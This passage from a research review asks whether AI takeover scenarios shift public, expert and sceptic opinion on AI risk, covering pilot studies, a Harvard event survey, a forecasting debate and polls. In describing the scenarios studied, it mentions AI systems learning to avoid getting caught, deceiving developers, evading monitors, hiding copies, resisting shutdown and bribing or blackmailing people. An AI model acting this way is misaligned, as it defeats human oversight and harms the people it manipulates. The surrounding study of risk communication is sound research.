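The pilot is especially relevant because one of the texts was close to a takeover scenario. In it, companies train AI systems not to misbehave, but the systems learn to avoid getting caught. An AI that once stole money whenever it could now steals only when nobody will notice. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand AIs more decisions, until AIs run finance and military strategy and nobody can take back control without falling behind. The other texts covered experts' warnings, the way AI systems pursue goals literally, and an analogy in which an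 eight-year-old has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company.

The story produced the largest average changes, at 1.88 for concern and 2.04 for support on Wilson's scoring system. The text on literal goals produced the smallest, at 1.24 and 1.60. The differences between texts were not significant, though their direction is mildly encouraging for people who favour scenarios. With 25 people per text, the pilot could reliably detect only differences of about 0.79 SD or more between any two texts.

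Wilson also reported a Cohen's *f* of 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for regulation, and concluded that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. But *f* measures how much the texts' average effects differ from one another, so it would be zero if all four texts had made people much more worried by the same amount. With four groups of 25, chance alone typically produces an *f* of about 0.18, so the figure for regulation is what one would expect if all four texts raised support equally or not at all.

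The more basic problem is that people are bad at reporting how their own opinions have changed. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) compared such reports with the results of randomised experiments. In one test, participants read about a little-known Republican politician whom a Democratic colleague had accused of making inappropriate sexual comments. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference.

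The randomised experiment showed almost the reverse. Graham and Coppock compared support for the politician between participants who read about the accusation and those who read about him without it. The accusation reduced Republicans' support by about two points on a seven-point scale but made almost no difference among Democrats, probably because few of them would have supported him anyway. Many Democrats had apparently used the question about change to express their existing dislike of him.

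*Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* confirms that direct questions about change also gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons, slightly worse than chance. When Graham and Coppock instead asked people for their current opinion and then what it would have been without the information, the answers gave the wrong direction in only three of the 20.

Wilson's participants may also have been reporting what they already thought. About 70% of Americans in the Rethink Priorities survey had wanted an AI regulator without reading any of his texts. If many people in the pilot already supported regulation too, they may have chosen "more supportive" just to express that support. Roniger avoided this problem by asking people for their current views and comparing them with a control group's.

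### Why concern might not change policy views

Many people already support strict rules for AI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. A scenario cannot turn these people into supporters, but it may make them care more about the issue or act on it, which a yes-or-no question would miss. Support can also rise further when it is already high. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, 64% already wanted intervention, and the pessimistic statement raised support by 6.7 points, equivalent to winning over nearly a fifth of the remaining 36%.

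People also support regulation for reasons other than worry. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 72% of Americans said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in everyday life, yet most wanted a regulator. Policy views can also change without an increase in perceived risk. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) reported an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who used generative AI did not feel more at risk and became more positive about the technology, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Conversely, Ashkinaze and colleagues' stories about science funding made a risk feel much closer but did not significantly change policy attitudes compared with irrelevant writing.

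Political views can also keep concern from becoming support for regulation. Roniger noted that Republicans already saw AI as riskier but were less supportive of regulating it. Somebody who distrusts the federal government may find a takeover scenario entirely convincing and still not want a federal agency to handle the problem. A different proposal, such as making companies legally liable for harm, would probably do more to win that person's support than a more detailed account of the danger.

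A takeover scenario could even weaken support for regulation by making it look useless. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, a forum post on AI governance, applies the extended parallel process model, in which fear is useful only if people also believe in a remedy. In many takeover stories, the takeover happens only because every safeguard fails. A reader who watches an AI deceive its developers, evade its monitors and manipulate a government could reasonably conclude that a new inspection regime would fail too.

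Researchers could test this by giving participants the same scenario with randomly assigned endings. In one version, inspectors would find the AI's hidden copies and shut it down. In another, they would arrive too late. A third would end before the inspection, to show whether the successful ending raised support or the failed one lowered it. Participants would then say how likely a takeover is, whether inspections would work and whether they want them. The successful ending might make takeover seem less likely while raising support for inspections. If so, the least frightening version would be the most useful to a campaign for regulation.

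## Which audiences change their minds?

Advocates often hope to persuade people who have never heard the case for AI risk, and these people seemed to change their views the most at the Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

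Attendees estimated P(doom) before and after the event, on the assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both times. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could move only by a whole range at a time. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times.

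The table groups attendees by how much they said they had already heard or read about the arguments. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

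The fall among experts comes from two people. Two people moving in random directions would both move down a quarter of the time, so this is hardly evidence that the event reassured experts. The difference in upward moves is more reliable, because nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates and none of the ten experts did. Chance would produce a gap like that only about one time in 400.

The study had no control group, but everyone attended the same evening event and answered the same question twice, so anything that affected them all equally cannot explain why newcomers' answers shifted more. Demand effects may have been unequal, though, because people with no settled opinion may be quicker to give the answer the speaker seems to want, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker also co-wrote the paper, so he had an interest in the results.

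Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which could have created some of the pattern. People who had just heard several surprising arguments might have realised how little they had known and answered "a little", while people who heard nothing new might have answered "a great deal". In that case, familiarity would have affected whether people were persuaded, and being persuaded would also have affected how familiar they said they were.

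Many attendees are also missing from the results. Of about 180 people in the room, 129 answered the first survey, and 40 of those did not complete the second. If none of the 40 changed their estimates, the average rise across all 129 was about 4.4 points rather than 6.4.

The Harvard newcomers were also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their first estimates were not significantly different from those of people who knew the subject well. For comparison, the median estimate in AI Impacts' poll of Americans was 11%. The newcomers already took the conclusion seriously, so their response is weak evidence of how more doubtful newcomers would respond.

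### Are newcomers easier to persuade?

It is reasonable to expect newcomers to change their estimates more than experts do. Someone who already knows every argument in a talk has presumably taken them into account, so hearing them again is no reason to change an estimate. An expert who doesn't change her estimate may therefore be reasonable rather than stubborn, and a takeover scenario could still persuade her if it contained a step she had not considered.

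Other experiments give this idea only partial support. People who knew less about their topic seemed to respond more to the As-If Machine's personal stories, but Alexander's essays raised concern among readers, most of whom already knew the AI risk debate. Most of the Americans in AI Impacts' poll were probably new to the arguments, yet 65% of them did not change their P(doom).

People who are easily persuaded may also easily change their minds back. At Harvard, newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than twice the average rise. This added confidence could make their new opinions last longer, or it could be a temporary effect of having just heard one articulate speaker. Kestin and Soares did not survey them again.

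Knowing more about AI in general does not seem to make people less worried. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a YouGov poll from late 2024 in which 36% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, the figure was 49%. Learning about AI may have worried them, or worry may have led them to learn about it.

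### Machine-learning researchers

People who build AI are harder to persuade, partly because they have their own views on what counts as evidence. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a pilot study in which about 28 researchers with papers at leading machine-learning conferences rated introductory materials on AI safety. They rated how much they liked each item, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

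The researchers preferred technical pieces by people who work in machine learning. They rated a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest and pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith lowest, though both are popular among people already worried about AI. Researchers often complained that the materials were too philosophical, too speculative or too focused on fear, and many wanted empirical evidence.

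Several readers of the post pointed out that the ratings did not measure persuasion, so the result may be less discouraging than it looks for takeover scenarios, which are speculative almost by definition. Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk, so researchers could agree with nearly all of it and go back to work unaffected. One reader suggested asking how much each piece had changed people's minds. Another suggested swapping the authors' names, since researchers may call an idea "speculative" when a stranger proposes it and "deep" when a respected colleague does.

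The study is also old. Gates and Burns published it in December 2022, before researchers had much experience with AI agents. Some objections that were reasonable then would be harder to defend now, and researchers who wanted empirical evidence have much more to examine.

Field's newer survey of AI experts suggests that a scenario could help by introducing readers to basic ideas from AI safety research, which many respondents had not come across. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Respondents who knew such concepts were less likely to dismiss the danger. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we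 can always just turn off" AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of other respondents.

A takeover scenario can answer that objection directly. But it is unclear whether unfamiliarity causes the scepticism, as Field suggests it does. Roughly a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, who know these concepts from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

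### Sceptics who argued for eight weeks

A long discussion with well-informed opponents should persuade sceptics if they only need someone to explain how an AI takeover could happen. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a discussion that the Forecasting Research Institute arranged in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, and two were domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well.

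The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts.

Afterwards, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%. It is doubtful that the sceptics became more worried as a group, because their average estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

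Six concerned participants lowered their P(doom) estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. These three had not become less convinced by the argument. Successful warnings can therefore lower P(doom), which makes it an unreliable measure of persuasion.

The institute recruited the sceptics from its earlier four-month tournament, in which they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% despite hearing the other side's arguments, so they were likely to be hard to persuade. Their resistance shows that some careful people remain unconvinced after a long debate, but it is poor evidence about sceptics who have read only one article.

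### Was a missing mechanism the problem?

The sceptics objected to gaps in the story. They argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and that killing everyone is hard because people live in many places. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, one concerned participant listed the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying". Another listed nearly the opposite argument, that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for estimating its probability.

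The second objection is more serious for advocates of takeover scenarios. Some sceptics thought an AI would need much better robots to threaten humanity, and a concerned participant replied that it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. Scenarios provide this kind of detail, but a sceptic could accept that an AI might bribe or blackmail people and still think the whole chain of events very unlikely.

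Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a disaster that killed more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median estimates were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. The sceptics thought this disaster about ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing everyone explains part of the disagreement. But most of the gap remained, and the two groups should have nearly agreed if the sceptics had doubted only that an AI could reach the last survivors.

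Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing and motive. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics also saw no strong reason to think an AI would want to harm people, when it could have so many other goals. A scenario that describes how an AI seizes power doesn't address that objection unless it also explains why the AI would try.

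Catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not have counted, so these figures are lower than P(doom) would be if it included permanent disempowerment. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they now thought that kind of takeover was more likely.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so the sceptics had probably heard how a takeover might happen. They were more open to demonstrations than to arguments. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from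 about 0.1% to 1%. That is still low, but it is a tenfold increase, whereas eight weeks of argument had barely changed their minds. This fits Engagious's results with a very different audience, for whom an account of a real incident seemed to work better than warnings from executives.

But Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI abilities would do little to settle the disagreement. Superforecasters in the earlier tournament predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025. A sceptic can be that wrong about how fast AI improves and still doubt that it would turn against people.

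### Where the public starts now

Few people are as hard to persuade as these forecasters, but many already have some experience of AI. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025 and found that 58% had used an AI chatbot. A third of those users, or about one adult in five, used one daily or frequently. But people can use a chatbot without knowing anything about the argument for AI takeover, so these users could still be newcomers in the sense that mattered at Harvard.

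Concern about extinction is also common. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens between 31 March and 2 April how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Eighteen per cent were very concerned, 27% were somewhat concerned, and 38% had little or no concern. Another 18% were not sure, and they may be the easiest to persuade in either direction.

YouGov found almost the same level of concern in April 2023 (46% very or somewhat concerned) as in 2026 (45%), although the figure was only 36% in late 2024. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed views about AI's risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in its 2022 survey.

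Support for regulation leaves less room for improvement. In the 2026 YouGov poll, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated and only 4% wanted it to be less regulated. When support is already this high, a persuasive message produces a smaller rise, which researchers call a ceiling effect. If a share *f* of the people who don't yet support a measure change their minds, and support starts at *p*, it rises by

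f × (1 − p).

The table shows how much support rises if a message persuades one in five non-supporters and loses no supporters. The last column gives the number of people needed in each group to detect the rise reliably.

| Support at the start | Rise (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | about 380 |
| 75% | 5 | about 1,090 |
| 93% | 1.4 | about 4,700 |

The bottom row matches the Harvard audience, 93% of whom agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, agreement had risen only to 96%, but the share who *strongly* agreed had risen from 73% to 85%. Experiments on policy support could also avoid much of the ceiling effect by measuring how strongly people hold a view. In the YouGov poll, for example, only 48% wanted AI to be "much more" regulated.

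Most people's P(doom), the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe, has room to rise, and more than half of Americans did not say they were concerned about extinction. If a takeover scenario fails to raise perceived likelihood in a new experiment, it probably won't be because participants' estimates were already high.

Older experiments are also harder to apply today because audiences start with different knowledge and experience. Alexander's essays in 2016 and the Existential Risk Observatory's first news items in 2022 introduced many people to an idea that has since become familiar, so repeating those studies now would probably raise awareness less. But a takeover scenario could have a larger effect now if experience with AI agents has made its early steps easier to believe.

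Experiments from different years are difficult to compare because public concern changes. Concern about extinction differed by nine or ten points between YouGov's polls, a larger difference than most messages have produced. If researchers tested a scenario this year and compared it with an argument tested in 2024, they could easily mistake a change in public mood for an effect of the scenario. Even the spring 2026 figures may be out of date, since YouGov collected them five months before Jacob Coxon's warning.
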